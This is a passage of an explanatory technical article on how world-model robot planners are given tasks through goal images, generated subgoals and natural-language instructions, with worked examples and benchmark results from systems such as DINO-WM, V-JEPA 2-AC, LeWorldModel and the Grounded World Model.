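# How to tell a world-model agent its task: goal images, natural language, temporal logic and reward machines

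## How a world-model agent plans, and where its task enters

A world model is a learned model of how an agent's surroundings change when the agent acts. It predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action the agent is considering (Yann LeCun, in LeCun and Manyika, *Learning Abstractions*, 2026). Control engineers have planned with models that make this kind of prediction, called forward models, since the 1950s (LeCun, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, 2022). More recently, neural networks have learned these models from recordings, often from little more than camera images and motor commands.

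An agent with a world model can predict the outcome of a course of action before taking it. To choose between outcomes, it also needs a way to score them. The predictions don't provide one, so someone has to state the task in a form that a planning program can turn into a score. Four such forms are in use: a picture of the desired end state (a goal image); an instruction in ordinary language; a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for saying what must hold always, eventually or in a certain order; and a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks progress and gives rewards. A fifth proposal adds formal safety constraints to a goal given as a picture or a sentence.

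For example, a kitchen robot might have to rinse a cup before putting it on the shelf, and never cross the wet floor. This task combines an end state, an order and a prohibition, and the ways of specifying a task differ greatly in how well they express these.

### States, actions and rewards

A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot stands, where the cup is, and which tiles are wet. An *action* is a command to the robot, and a *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. A *trace* is the sequence of states the robot passes through as it acts. In logic, a trace usually records only which basic statements, such as "the cup is on the shelf", are true at each moment.

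The robot has no direct access to the state. It receives images, and an encoder compresses each image into a vector or set of vectors, called an embedding or latent state, which the world model uses. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) defines a latent state as a summary of everything the agent has observed and done so far, but in practice the memory is often short. The predictor in *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), a small world model that learns from raw pixels, uses at most three frames.

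Reinforcement learning trains agents with *reward*, a number the agent receives after each step. A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the latest transition (the state before, the action, and the state after). A Markov reward can easily express the ban on the wet floor, since every crossing is visible in the step in which it happens and the reward can drop at that step. The order of rinsing and shelving is harder to express. When the cup touches the shelf, the reward should depend on whether the robot rinsed it earlier, but a rinsed cup that has since dried may look just like an unrinsed one. Either the state must include a record of the rinsing, or the reward must depend on earlier steps in the trace.

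### The planning loop

Most planners built on learned world models run the same cycle. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, set it out for a model that predicts the output of DINOv2, a pretrained image encoder which they leave unchanged:

1. The encoder turns the current camera image into a latent state.
2. The planner proposes a batch of candidate action sequences, each a few steps long.
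3. For each candidate, the world model predicts the next latent state, feeds that prediction back in with the next action, and so on to the end of the sequence.
4. A cost function gives each predicted future a number, lower for better.
5. The planner uses the scores to propose better candidates, and repeats steps 3 to 5 for a set number of rounds.
6. The robot carries out the first action or first few actions of the winning sequence, takes a new image, and the cycle starts again.

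In symbols, the model predicts $\hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(\hat z_t, a_t)$, and the planner looks for the sequence of $H$ actions with the lowest planning cost $J$:

$$a^*_{1:H} = \arg\min_{a_{1:H}} J(\hat z_1, \dots, \hat z_H)$$

Step 6 matters because prediction errors accumulate when a model runs on its own output, and a new image clears them. When Zhou and colleagues had their agent execute a whole plan without taking new images, it succeeded in 80% of trials in a simulated maze and 74% in a task with a wall and a door. With replanning, it succeeded in 98% and 96%. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, replanning raised the success rate only from 86% to 90%.

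The search in steps 2 to 5 usually uses the *cross-entropy method*. It draws candidate plans at random from a bell curve, keeps the few with the lowest cost, moves and narrows the curve to fit them, and draws again. Suppose the robot must push a cup to a mark 12 cm to its right, the plan is a single push, and the model predicts that the cup always comes to rest 2 cm to the right of where the gripper stops. The best push is then 10 cm. The cost is the squared distance between the cup's predicted position and the mark, and the search starts from a curve with mean 0 and a spread (standard deviation) of 8 cm.

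| Round | Six sampled pushes (cm) | Two cheapest | New mean | New spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9, −4, 1, 3, 7, 12 | 7 and 12 | 9.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 6, 8, 9.2, 10.6, 11.5, 13 | 9.2 and 10.6 | 9.9 | 0.7 |

In the first round, the pushes of 12 cm and 7 cm have costs of 4 and 9. The push of −9 cm has a cost of 361, so the planner discards it. By the third round, nearly all samples are within 1.5 cm of the right answer, and the planner returns the mean of the last curve.

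Real plans have many numbers instead of one, and the batches are larger. Maes and colleagues sample 300 plans per round, keep the best 30 and run up to 30 rounds, with each plan covering 25 time steps of the simulator. *Zhengrong*, a world model from November 2026, uses the same 300 plans and 30 rounds. That makes up to 9,000 predicted futures for one decision, which is slow with a large model. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), which used the loop to control real robot arms, each action took 16 seconds with 800 samples and 10 rounds, and a video-generating model in the same role took four minutes with a tenth as many samples. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, reduce the number of predicted futures to nine by training a network to improve the plan directly. The cross-entropy method can also settle on a plan that is decent but not the best, and it works less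 well as the number of action dimensions grows.

The cross-entropy method is convenient because all it needs from the task is a score for each plan. The score can be a distance between embeddings, a rating from a vision-language model or a reward from an automaton. Planners that follow the gradient of the cost also need the cost to change smoothly with the actions. LeCun favours gradient-based planning where the model and the cost are well behaved. When Zhou and colleagues tried it in the maze, it had a 22% success rate, against 80% for the cross-entropy method without replanning. But the cross-entropy method still needs scores that differ between plans. If the score is only pass or fail and all 300 plans fail, the choice of the best 30 is arbitrary and the round does not improve the search.

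### The task as a cost

In the loop above, the task appears only in the cost $J$, so the same predictions can serve a different task if the cost changes. The standard reference for this separation is LeCun, who proposed an agent made of separate modules: perception, a world model, a cost, an actor that proposes actions, a short-term memory, and a "configurator" that sets up the others for the current task. The cost module returns a single number, which the agent acts to keep low. Part of that number comes from a hard-wired "intrinsic cost" that training cannot alter, and part from a trainable critic that estimates future intrinsic cost. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a shorter account from a few months earlier, gives two examples of what the fixed part would penalise: damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints.

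LeCun gives practical reasons for steering an agent through its cost function. An objective takes less work to design than a whole behaviour, and an agent with an objective can look for another way to meet it when conditions change, whereas a preset behaviour breaks. He does not claim to have invented the parts, and describes the loop as essentially model-predictive control from engineering. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, add that the cost function is known, so the agent can apply it to a prediction instead of having to act to find out an action's cost, as in reinforcement learning.

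Recent systems separate the world model from the task more strictly than LeCun did. His configurator adjusts perception, the world model and the cost to suit the task. Maes and colleagues train on recordings that contain no rewards or task labels, then keep the model fixed during planning, so that a new task changes only the cost. The robot model in *V-JEPA 2* learned from under 62 hours of robot-arm video, with no indication of what each attempt was for or whether it had worked. The same model was then used for reaching, grasping, and picking up and placing objects. Zhou and colleagues defend this separation by arguing that a model trained towards particular rewards becomes specific to those tasks.

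The cost can depend only on what the latent state retains, and Kim stresses that a state good enough for predicting future observations may lack distinctions that matter for choosing actions. If the encoder discards the sheen on wet kitchen tiles, no cost computed from its output can penalise stepping on them. Costs also differ in which predicted states they include. LeCun's sums a cost over every state along the way, while *DINO-WM*, *LeWorldModel* and *V-JEPA 2* score only the last state, by its distance from the embedding of a goal image. Scoring only the last state ignores any wet floor the robot crossed in the middle of the plan. Summing over every state fixes this, but it still can't account for whether the rinsing came first unless the states themselves record it.

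Rinsing and shelving a cup takes far longer than the plan's 25 time steps, so each plan covers only part of the chore, and something outside the planning loop has to track the robot's progress.

### Tasks built in by training

Other agents acquire their task earlier, during training. In the Dreamer family, the agent trains a policy on the futures and rewards that its world model predicts, then uses that policy at run time without planning, as Sommer and Schilling note. *TD-MPC2* (2023) is closer to the loop above because it plans at run time in a learned latent space, but it ranks plans by rewards and long-run values that it has learned to predict. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simplified training objective for TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2. It reduces errors in the predicted reward and value, which both concern the task, and in the predicted next latent state.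 One TD-MPC2 model can cover many tasks, but it must learn a separate code for each by training with that task's rewards.

Many researchers in reinforcement learning regard this as the normal case. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), reports that the field often defines a world model narrowly, as a transition function together with a reward predictor. The same textbook ranks TD-MPC2, which uses this arrangement, among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control as of the mid-2020s. The drawback is that when the owner of the kitchen robot thinks of a new chore, the agent needs rewards for that chore and more training.

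Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are policies that map images and an instruction directly to motor commands, with no explicit cost. The owner can type a new instruction at any time, but its effect on the robot's behaviour depends on the demonstrations in the training data, and there is no score to inspect or replace. Zhou and colleagues object that such a policy must already contain the solution to every task when training ends. *V-JEPA 2* directly compares its planner with Octo, a 2024 policy retrained on data from the same type of robot arm. Both systems received their tasks as goal images, and both moved the arm to a target position in every trial. When the task was to pick up a cup and place it, the planner succeeded in 80% of trials and Octo in 15%, over ten trials in each of two laboratories. The result shows that planning can work on real arms, but with so few trials and only one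 rival policy, it is weak evidence about which approach is better.

The distinction between planners and policies is also becoming less clear. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model that can either output actions directly, given a goal, or score sampled actions by predicting where they lead. LeCun had already suggested training a fast policy to imitate the planner's choices. In such hybrids, the task enters both as an input to the policy and as a cost for the planner, and the two may not match.

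### Three yardsticks

*Expressiveness* is the range of tasks that a form can express. *Ambiguity* is the range of behaviours that fit a single statement. *Faithfulness* is how closely the agent's behaviour matches the task as stated, which may differ from what its author meant.

Suppose the owner gives the kitchen robot a photograph of the cup on the shelf. The photograph cannot show "only then" or "never", so its expressiveness is poor for this chore. It is also highly ambiguous, since it is consistent with rinsing the cup or skipping the sink, and with going around the puddle or driving through it. Faithfulness can still be perfect, because a robot that drives through the puddle and shelves a dirty cup has matched the photograph exactly.

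The English sentence does better on the first count because it states the whole chore. But the owner has not said whether a splash of cold water counts as rinsing, whether a damp tile counts as wet, or whether the robot may reach over the puddle with its arm. Whether the robot follows the sentence also depends on the network that converts words into a score. If that network gives little weight to "only then", the planner will find plans that score well with the steps in the wrong order.

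A temporal logic formula can specify both the order and the prohibition. Once its symbols have a definite meaning, a completed trace either satisfies the formula or violates it. But the planner gets the truth value of "the robot is on wet floor" from a detector that processes camera images. If the detector misses a thin film of clear water, the robot can drive through the puddle while its recorded trace still satisfies the formula.

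## The case for goal images and goal embeddings

A goal image shows the state the agent should bring about. For the kitchen robot, it would be a frame from the robot's own camera, with the cup upright on the shelf, the gripper empty and the arm drawn back. The frame leaves out the rinsing and the wet floor, so the argument for goal images concerns only where everything should end up.

### Showing instead of describing

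A goal image has the same form as the robot's other camera images, so the encoder that processes the current view can also process the goal. The agent doesn't need to have learned what "cup" and "shelf" refer to, as it would to follow a sentence, or have a detector for each basic statement, as it would to follow a temporal logic formula.

A picture can also be more precise than words. In *Act2Goal*, a paper on a control system for robot arms, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) call visual goals a "compact and unambiguous task specification". They argue that language often lacks the detail that fine manipulation needs, while a picture directly records how objects are arranged. Some results are easier to show than to describe, such as a word in a particular person's handwriting, food plated the way a chef wants it, or a plug pushed fully into its socket. To describe the plate, the chef would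 have to give a position and an angle for every item. A photograph of the plate is still ambiguous, though, because it doesn't show which details matter.

Goal images also make training data easy to produce. Any frame in a recording can serve as the goal for the frames before it, since the recording shows one way of getting there. *Act2Goal* uses this to improve through practice. After each short stretch of movement, it treats the final camera image as if it had been the goal, and trains its policy to repeat the actions that led there. On difficult tasks unlike its training data, this raised a real robot's success rate from 30% to 90% within minutes. Nobody had to write a reward or judge the attempts, although people still sometimes had to reset the objects.

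The last argument is that one world model can serve every task, since a new task needs only a new goal image. The format allows this, but the model's predictions must also stay accurate on the way to the new goal. The benchmark *AnyGoal* (October 2026) tests world models on goals that require new combinations of familiar states and actions. A diverse set of models had difficulty with these goals, even when the training data covered the relevant states and actions separately.

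### The goal-distance cost

To plan towards a picture, the agent encodes it once, which gives a goal embedding $z_g$. For each candidate plan, the world model predicts the embedding $\hat z_H$ of the state after the last action. The planning cost is the squared distance between the two:

$$J = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2, \qquad z_g = \mathrm{enc}(o_g)$$

where $o_g$ is the goal image. The planner subtracts one list of numbers from the other, squares each difference and adds up the squares. *DINO-WM* and LeWorldModel both use this cost. V-JEPA 2-AC, the version of V-JEPA 2 that predicts the effects of a robot's actions, adds up the absolute differences instead.

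Whether the planner uses squared or absolute differences can change which plan it picks. Suppose an embedding has four numbers and the goal is (2, 0, 1, 5). Plan A leads to (2, 0, 1, 2), which is off by 3 in one place. Plan B leads to (3, 1, 2, 6), which is off by 1 in all four. The squared differences add up to 9 for A and 4 for B, so the planner picks B. The absolute differences add up to 3 for A and 4 for B, so it picks A. Squaring gives more weight to a single large mismatch.

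The planner could compare the predicted and goal images pixel by pixel, but Oberweger, Schwingshackl and Murschitz (2026) point out in *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* that comparing their embeddings doesn't require as good a goal image. They add that this still compares how things look, whereas success in most robotic tasks depends on where things are.

The planner has no information about what the numbers in an embedding mean. Distance to the goal embedding is a useful measure only if a smaller distance generally means that the robot is closer to finishing. This assumption sometimes fails (see "Whether planners pursue the goal image they are given").

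### DINO-WM

Zhou, Pan and colleagues tested DINO-WM in six simulated environments, each with its own set of recordings and no rewards or expert demonstrations. In four of them, they drew 50 pairs of start and goal states and counted how often the agent reached the goal. It succeeded in 98% of trials in the maze, 96% at the wall, 90% with the T-shaped block and 92% when moving a two-jointed arm into a given pose. DreamerV3, an established world model that the team trained on the same recordings, reached 100% in the maze and at the wall, but only 64% with the arm and 30% with the block. TD-MPC2 failed every trial, but this is weak evidence of its usual performance because it relies on rewards to learn what to represent and had none here.

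The other two environments are better examples of goals that are hard to put into words. In one, a robot arm had to bend a rope into a given shape, and in the other it had to sweep loose particles into a square at a given place. The team scored both by Chamfer distance, which measures how far the points of the final arrangement lie from the nearest points of the desired one. DINO-WM scored 0.41 on the rope and 0.26 on the particles, compared with 1.11 and 0.37 for the best rival, though with only ten trials each.

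Success depended heavily on how much detail the embedding kept. DINOv2 divides an image into small patches and produces a vector for each one. Replacing these with a single vector for the whole image cut the success rate from 90% to 44% on the block task and from 96% to 58% on the wall task. A single vector from a general-purpose encoder apparently loses some of the spatial detail that makes a goal image precise.

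The team also tested the model in settings it had not seen in training. It reached 82% of its goals when the wall and door were in new positions, but only 34% when it had to push objects with new shapes.

### V-JEPA 2-AC

V-JEPA 2-AC applied the same method to real robot arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data. In the simplest task, the goal image showed the arm in a different position, and the robot always moved its gripper to within 4 cm of the target.

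The researchers also plotted the cost of different single movements in one of these tasks. The correct movement was about 10 cm in one direction, but the cost was lowest at about 5 cm. So the planner got the direction right but underestimated the distance, and since it replans after every action, it could cover the rest in later steps. The cost changed smoothly around this minimum, which makes the search easier.

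Tasks involving objects were harder. The table gives success rates averaged over both laboratories, with ten trials in each, next to those of Octo, the policy that received the same kind of goal images.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
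| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Oddly, the planner did better at picking up and placing a box than at just grasping one. With ten trials per laboratory, some of the gap may be chance. The robot also received three goal pictures for picking and placing but only one for grasping.

Goal images also work better from some camera positions than others. V-JEPA 2-AC has to infer from the image which way the arm will move, and the researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well for all the tasks.

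### LeWorldModel

DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC both use large encoders trained beforehand on other data. Maes and colleagues train a small encoder and the predictor together, from the recordings alone. The obvious way to do this is to minimise the error in the predicted embeddings, but that has a trivial solution called collapse: the encoder gives every image the same embedding, which is then perfectly easy to predict. After a collapse, every plan would have a distance of zero from every goal and the goal image would be useless. LeWorldModel therefore adds a second term to its training loss:

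$$\mathcal L = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

SIGReg takes a batch of embeddings $Z$, projects them onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far each projection differs from a standard bell curve. A collapsed encoder would produce a single spike in every projection, which SIGReg penalizes heavily. The weight $\lambda$, usually 0.1, is the only setting that needs much tuning.

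The resulting model has 15 million parameters and represents an image as a single vector of 192 numbers. It trains in a few hours on one graphics processor and plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. It succeeded in 96% of trials with the T-shaped block, so a single vector can be enough for precise goals if the encoder learns from the right recordings.

Oberweger and colleagues later reran the released model on its four tasks, with ten sets of 50 trials each, and measured how often random actions succeed.

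| Task | Published | Rerun | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go through a door to a point in another room | 87% | 86% | 25% |
| Move a two-jointed arm into a pose | 86% | 82% | 11% |
| Push a T-shaped block | 96% | 86% | 2% |
| Pick up and place a cube | 74% | 70% | 46% |

The first three results hold up reasonably well, but the cube result is much weaker than it looks. The goal in each trial is a frame from 25 time steps later in the same recording, and the cube has often hardly moved by then. A trial counts as a success if the cube is within 4 cm of its target, wherever the gripper is. Fu and colleagues found that a robot that does nothing passes 42.7% of the time. In a separate set of trials, Sommer and Schilling measured 56% for a robot that does nothing. They calculated that LeWorldModel's 74% therefore amounts to success on about 41% of the trials that required the robot to do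 something, or (74 − 56) / (100 − 56).

The planner caused part of this shortfall. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) keeps LeWorldModel's encoder and predictor unchanged, but replaces the planner and adds a component that reads out the final state. Average success over the four tasks rose from 77.5% to 94.8%, and success on the cube rose from 62% to 100%. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these changes, but LeWorldModel's predictions were evidently good enough for far better results than its original planner achieved.

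### Where the picture comes from

In these experiments, the goal images came from simulators, recordings or researchers who set up the scene. The owner of a kitchen robot has none of these sources. To photograph the cup on the shelf from the robot's point of view, the owner would first have to put it there, which would complete the task without the robot. A goal image makes more sense for a result that the robot should produce many times, such as a standard table setting, because the owner can reuse one photograph as long as the room and the camera stay much the same.

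A single goal image is often not enough. To pick up an object and place it elsewhere, V-JEPA 2-AC needed two subgoal images in addition to the final one. The first showed the gripper holding the object, and the second showed the object near its destination. The planner worked towards the first image for 4 time steps, the second for 10, and the final one for 4.

The extra images are necessary because the planner looked only one action ahead. When the gripper is empty, no single action brings the cup nearer to its destination, so the distance to the final image does little to guide the planner to fetch the cup first. A planner that looked further ahead could in principle find a plan that starts by grasping the cup, but the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and prediction errors accumulate.

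For the kitchen robot, the pictures might show the cup in the gripper, the cup under a running tap, the cup in front of the shelf, and the cup on the shelf. This series shows that the rinsing comes before the shelving, which a single photograph cannot do. But someone has to produce all four pictures and decide how long the robot should spend on each. V-JEPA 2-AC switches subgoals after a set number of time steps, whether or not the robot has reached the current one, so the planner moves on to the tap even if the gripper has missed the cup.

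*V-JEPA 2* lists the need for goal images among its system's limitations and suggests that people may find it more natural to state goals in language. Oberweger and colleagues offer another alternative to goal images for tasks that concern an object's position. They train a small network to construct the goal embedding from the current embedding and a three-dimensional target position. The planner then minimises the usual distance. This method requires training data labelled with target positions, so it loses some of the freedom from labels that makes goal images attractive.

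### Subgoals predicted from demonstrations

In *FF-JEPA*, Masip, Swinnen and colleagues (2026) argue that long tasks are hard for goal-image planners partly because the image shows the outcome but not how to reach it. Their system learns the route from demonstrations, using a subgoal predictor that is separate from the world model. The world model trains on recordings of a simulated robot's actions, with no information about tasks. The subgoal predictor trains on recordings of the same robot completing the task, each with a short description but no record of the actions.

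At run time, the subgoal predictor uses the current embedding and the description to predict the embeddings of the next three subgoals. The planner searches for actions that lead to the first one, using the squared distance as before. Then the predictor runs again from wherever the robot has ended up. This splits the long task into a series of short searches, and the system produces all the goal embeddings itself.

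In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a building to one of 20 named objects. With the final goal image and the same world model, an ordinary planner succeeded in 5% of trials, and a planner that also searched for its own intermediate steps succeeded in 29%. FF-JEPA reached 82% with a subgoal predictor that always outputs the same subgoal in a given situation, and 91% with one that samples from several possibilities. Sampling helped when the robot got stuck against a wall, because it eventually produced a subgoal that led the robot away, whereas the other predictor kept repeating the same one. In the block-pushing task, which scored how well the block covered its target, the ordinary planner got 0.15 and the better version of FF-JEPA got 0.82.

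These are large gains, but FF-JEPA had demonstrations of the tasks and the goal-image planners did not. The results are therefore stronger evidence for using demonstrations than against using goal images. FF-JEPA also loses some of the appeal of goal images because each new task requires new demonstrations, although the predictor kept a good part of its ability with only one to seven demonstrations per task in a set of ten kitchen tasks. The descriptions came from a fixed list and served mainly as labels, so the experiments don't show whether the system could follow a new instruction. All the experiments were in simulation.

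### Goal images generated from language

The other reply to the objection is to have a model generate the pictures. The *Act2Goal* system still needs a photograph of the final state, but its world model generates the frames in between. These frames are closely spaced in time for the next few moments and further apart towards the end, which gives the robot detailed guidance for its current movement and a rough outline of the rest. A second network converts the frames directly into actions, without searching over plans or minimising a distance.

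Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling World Model for Hierarchical Manipulation Policies*, also remove the need for the final photograph. In their system, VISTA, the user types an instruction, and a world model with 34 billion parameters breaks it into subtasks. For each subtask, the world model writes a short description and generates a picture of the result. A vision-language-action policy then uses the description, the picture and the current camera images to move the robot. As in Act2Goal, the picture is an input to the policy, not part of a planner's cost function.

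The researchers fine-tuned the policy on two hours of demonstrations with five objects, then tested it on 21 new objects in unfamiliar scenes. VISTA succeeded in 69% of trials, compared with 14% for a baseline policy that had the same structure but received only the language instruction. When the task was to pick up a soda bottle, the baseline gripped it like the cola can in its training data and failed, while VISTA's generated picture showed a grip that suited the bottle. A picture of a grasp has to show the angle of the gripper, which a sentence would rarely mention.

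The gap between 69% and 14% still does not measure the advantage of pictures over words, because the two systems differ in other ways. VISTA uses the large world model to interpret the instruction and divide the task into subtasks. Its policy also receives the written subtasks. That policy had an extra stage of training on 200,000 robot recordings with goal images and subtask descriptions.

A smaller experiment by Qian and colleagues separates some of these factors. They replaced the target objects with unfamiliar ones but kept the layout of the training scenes. The baseline succeeded in 4% of trials, a version that followed written subtasks in 31%, and VISTA in 67%. Written subtasks alone added 27 of the 63 percentage points. The other 36 could be due to the pictures, the extra training, or both. With the original five objects in their usual setting, all three versions succeeded in over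 90% of trials, and the baseline was slightly ahead. Pictures seem to help most when the robot has to handle something new.

Generated goal images can also be wrong. In some of VISTA's failures, the image showed the gripper just before it closed around the object, so the policy copied that pose, stopped too high and missed. In others, the image showed the gripper slightly too far to one side, and the policy followed it, so the real gripper hit the object. The tests on real robots also covered only picking up and placing objects.

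*Goal-VLA* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tries to catch such errors before the robot moves. It uses an image-generating vision-language model to generate a picture of the desired result, then checks and refines the picture over several rounds. From the final picture, it works out the object's target position and orientation and passes only these to the controller, so irrelevant details such as the background never reach it. The controller needs no training of its own.

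In both VISTA and Goal-VLA, the person states the task in words, and the system produces a picture as an intermediate step. The image generator fills in whatever the instruction leaves vague with a guess. If the owner of the kitchen robot asks for the cup "on the shelf", the generator picks which shelf and which way the handle points. The owner could look at the picture and reject it before the robot moves, which is harder with a vector or a list of motor commands.

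## The case for instructions in natural language

VISTA and Goal-VLA accept a task in words but turn it into an image before the robot moves. Other planners compute the planning cost directly from the instruction.

Li, Feng and colleagues make the most practical argument for instructions in *Grounded World Model* (2026): the owner can state the task before the robot acts, without having to obtain a goal image. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Conditioned World Modeling for Visual Navigation*, add that people who use mobile robots rarely have a picture of the place they want the robot to reach. Anyone who can ask a person to rinse a cup can also type that request to a robot, whereas few people can write a temporal logic formula.

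An instruction also lets the owner specify only what matters. "Put the cup on the shelf" mentions two objects and how they should end up. It leaves out the direction of the handle, the final position of the arm and the light in the room, so the planner can choose whatever is easiest. A photograph of the goal fixes all of these, and a planner that minimises the distance to the photograph penalises every difference its encoder retains. This freedom is a drawback if the owner cared about the handle but didn't mention it (see "What each format leaves open, and how people misstate tasks").

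A sentence can describe both the route and the destination. Dong and colleagues give the example of telling a robot to turn left at the corner after it passes a glass wall. Researchers have found three main ways to turn such a sentence into a planning cost.

### Comparing the predicted future with the instruction

DINO-WM's embeddings represent only images, so the distance from an embedding to a sentence has no meaning. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by building their Grounded World Model inside an existing video-retrieval model, a network that finds the video that best matches a written query. Such a network turns both videos and texts into vectors of length one, and places each video's vector close to those of the texts that describe it.

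The planner scores a candidate action sequence in five steps:

1. A renderer draws the robot's arm as the camera would see it at five moments during the sequence, on a black background.
2. The retrieval model's encoder processes these five frames together with the current camera image.
3. A predictor converts the result into the embedding of the video that the camera would record if the robot carried out the sequence. This includes what happens to the objects, which the rendered frames don't show.
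4. The last part of the retrieval model, called the readout, condenses the predicted embedding into a single vector. It does the same for the instruction, combined with the current image.
5. The cost is the negative of the cosine similarity between the two vectors.

In symbols, for an action sequence $a$, an instruction $\ell$ and a current image $o$:

$$C(a) = -\langle z_a, z_\ell\rangle, \qquad z_a = B(P(E(o, R(a)))), \qquad z_\ell = B(\ell, E(o))$$

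where $R$ is the renderer, $E$ the encoder, $P$ the predictor and $B$ the readout. The angle brackets mean that the planner multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. Suppose the vectors have only two numbers and the instruction "pick up the cup" becomes (0.6, 0.8). A future in which the arm lifts the cup might become (0.8, 0.6), with a cost of −0.96, and one in which it lifts a bowl might become (1, 0), with a cost of −0.6. The planner picks the first.

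Only the predictor needs training, and it learns from recordings of robot movements that contain no text. Only $\ell$ specifies the task, so the Grounded World Model keeps prediction separate from the task, which is also what makes goal-image planners flexible.

### The WISER test

Li and colleagues built a simulated test, WISER, to find out whether a robot can apply familiar movements to unfamiliar instructions. Each scene contains four coloured cubes and three printed pictures, and each instruction names a cube and the picture to put it on. The scenes cover 24 areas of general knowledge, such as animals, numbers and logos. Each area has one training scene and one test scene, with 12 tasks per scene, for a total of 288 training tasks and 288 test tasks. The test scenes have new pictures, new cube colours and new wording, but the 12 movements are the same as in training. In one test task,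 the robot has to put the purple cube on the logo of the fast-food chain known for its golden arches.

The Grounded World Model and ten VLAs learned from the same 1,728 demonstrations of the training tasks. During testing, the world model's planner repeatedly retrieved 12 recorded movements that suited the arm's current position and followed the one with the lowest cost. It completed 92% of the training tasks and 87% of the test tasks. The VLAs averaged 90% on the training tasks but only 22% on the test tasks, where the best reached 47%. They still moved the arm competently, but often to the wrong cube or picture. Two of them scored 8%, about the rate expected from choosing among the 12 movements at random.

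The VLAs may have lost some of their general knowledge during robot training. Before that training, the vision-language model inside the best VLA could point to the right picture in 81% of test cases. Afterwards, the VLA moved to the right picture in 51%. Pointing is easier than moving, so this comparison is only suggestive. Policies can also learn to ignore the instruction when they can infer the task from the scene. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy that saw only the images scored 44.6%, while one that also received the instruction scored 47.8%.

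The gap between 87% and 22% overstates the planner's advantage. The planner only had to choose among 12 ready-made movements, while the VLAs had to generate theirs. Li and colleagues also split each of the planner's instructions into "pick up" and "place" parts. When both were given whole instructions, the planner scored 73%, still well above the best VLA's 47%. Splitting the instructions lowered that VLA's score to 30%.

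To separate prediction errors from judgement errors, the researchers replaced the predicted futures with embeddings of what happened after each movement. They repeated this test with other embedding models.

| Embedding model | Test success with true futures | Test success with predicted futures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding, 8 billion parameters | 93% | 87% |
| WeMM-Embedding, 9 billion parameters | 88% | 76% |
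| Qwen3-VL-Embedding, 2 billion parameters | 33% | not tested |
| Perception Encoder | 0% | not tested |

With the best embedding model, imperfect prediction lowered the success rate by only 6 percentage points. With the weaker two, even perfect prediction would not have helped much, because the similarity score didn't identify the right future. The method therefore depends on the quality of an embedding model that someone else trained for another purpose. It also depends on the predictor. Scoring the rendered arm movements without predicting their effects reduced the success rate to 9%, close to chance. Generating a video of each future and encoding that gave 17%, because the videos looked plausible but didn't follow the robot's actions.

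### Trials on robot arms

Li and colleagues then trained a new predictor on about 75,000 recordings of real robot arms and 35,000 simulated ones, and tested it in scenes it had not been trained on. In one simulated test, the planner used the cross-entropy method to search for a pushing movement from scratch. When told to push a cube of a certain colour, it moved that cube at least 3 cm in 153 of 300 trials and never moved another cube. The language cost was evidently better at identifying the object than at finding the exact movement.

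In the larger tests, other software handled the movements. It proposed 16 grasps spread over all the objects on the table, without using the instruction. The language cost selected the object, and a separate network selected the grip. The results table covers 14 instructions in a simulated scene, with five trials each.

| System | How it received the task | Successes out of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded World Model | Instruction | 70 |
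| Grounded World Model, opposite camera | Instruction | 65 |
| TiPToP, a planner that uses a large commercial VLM | Instruction | 66 |
| π0.5, a VLA | Instruction | 37 |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Goal image | 25 |

The instructions included indirect descriptions, such as "the box that has the color of grass". One contained a negation ("neither a toy nor a container"), although embeddings often lose negation and word order (see "Which tasks each format can express"). All five failures with the opposite camera came from "the yellow object", a banana that looked small and shadowed from that side.

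V-JEPA 2-AC chose the wrong object or destination in all 45 of its failures, even though its goal images came from successful movements like those it could choose from. This supports using language, but the two world models also differ in their training and in how they represent actions. The result for π0.5 is weaker evidence about language because the model often reached for the right object and then dropped it. It had 37 successes counting brief lifts, but 7 under the rule used for the other systems. The test used a single arrangement of objects, and the researchers chose the main camera after trying both, so they don't expect the exact percentages to hold in other scenes.

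On a real robot arm, the Grounded World Model completed 55 of 60 trials and TiPToP completed 52. In each trial, the robot had to pick up an object, such as "the tool used to clean shoes", or place one somewhere, such as in "the container made of paper". The Grounded World Model chose the wrong target in two of its five failures. Scoring the 16 candidates took it about 2.5 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

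### Predicting subgoals from the instruction

A planner can also measure distance to goal embeddings, as in goal-image planning, but predict those embeddings from the instruction. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026) proposes LAGO, a system in which a single network makes two kinds of prediction. It predicts the next embedding from the current embedding and an action. It also predicts what the embedding will be when a given fraction of the remaining task is complete, using the current embedding, the instruction and that fraction. FF-JEPA uses a separate network for each kind of prediction.

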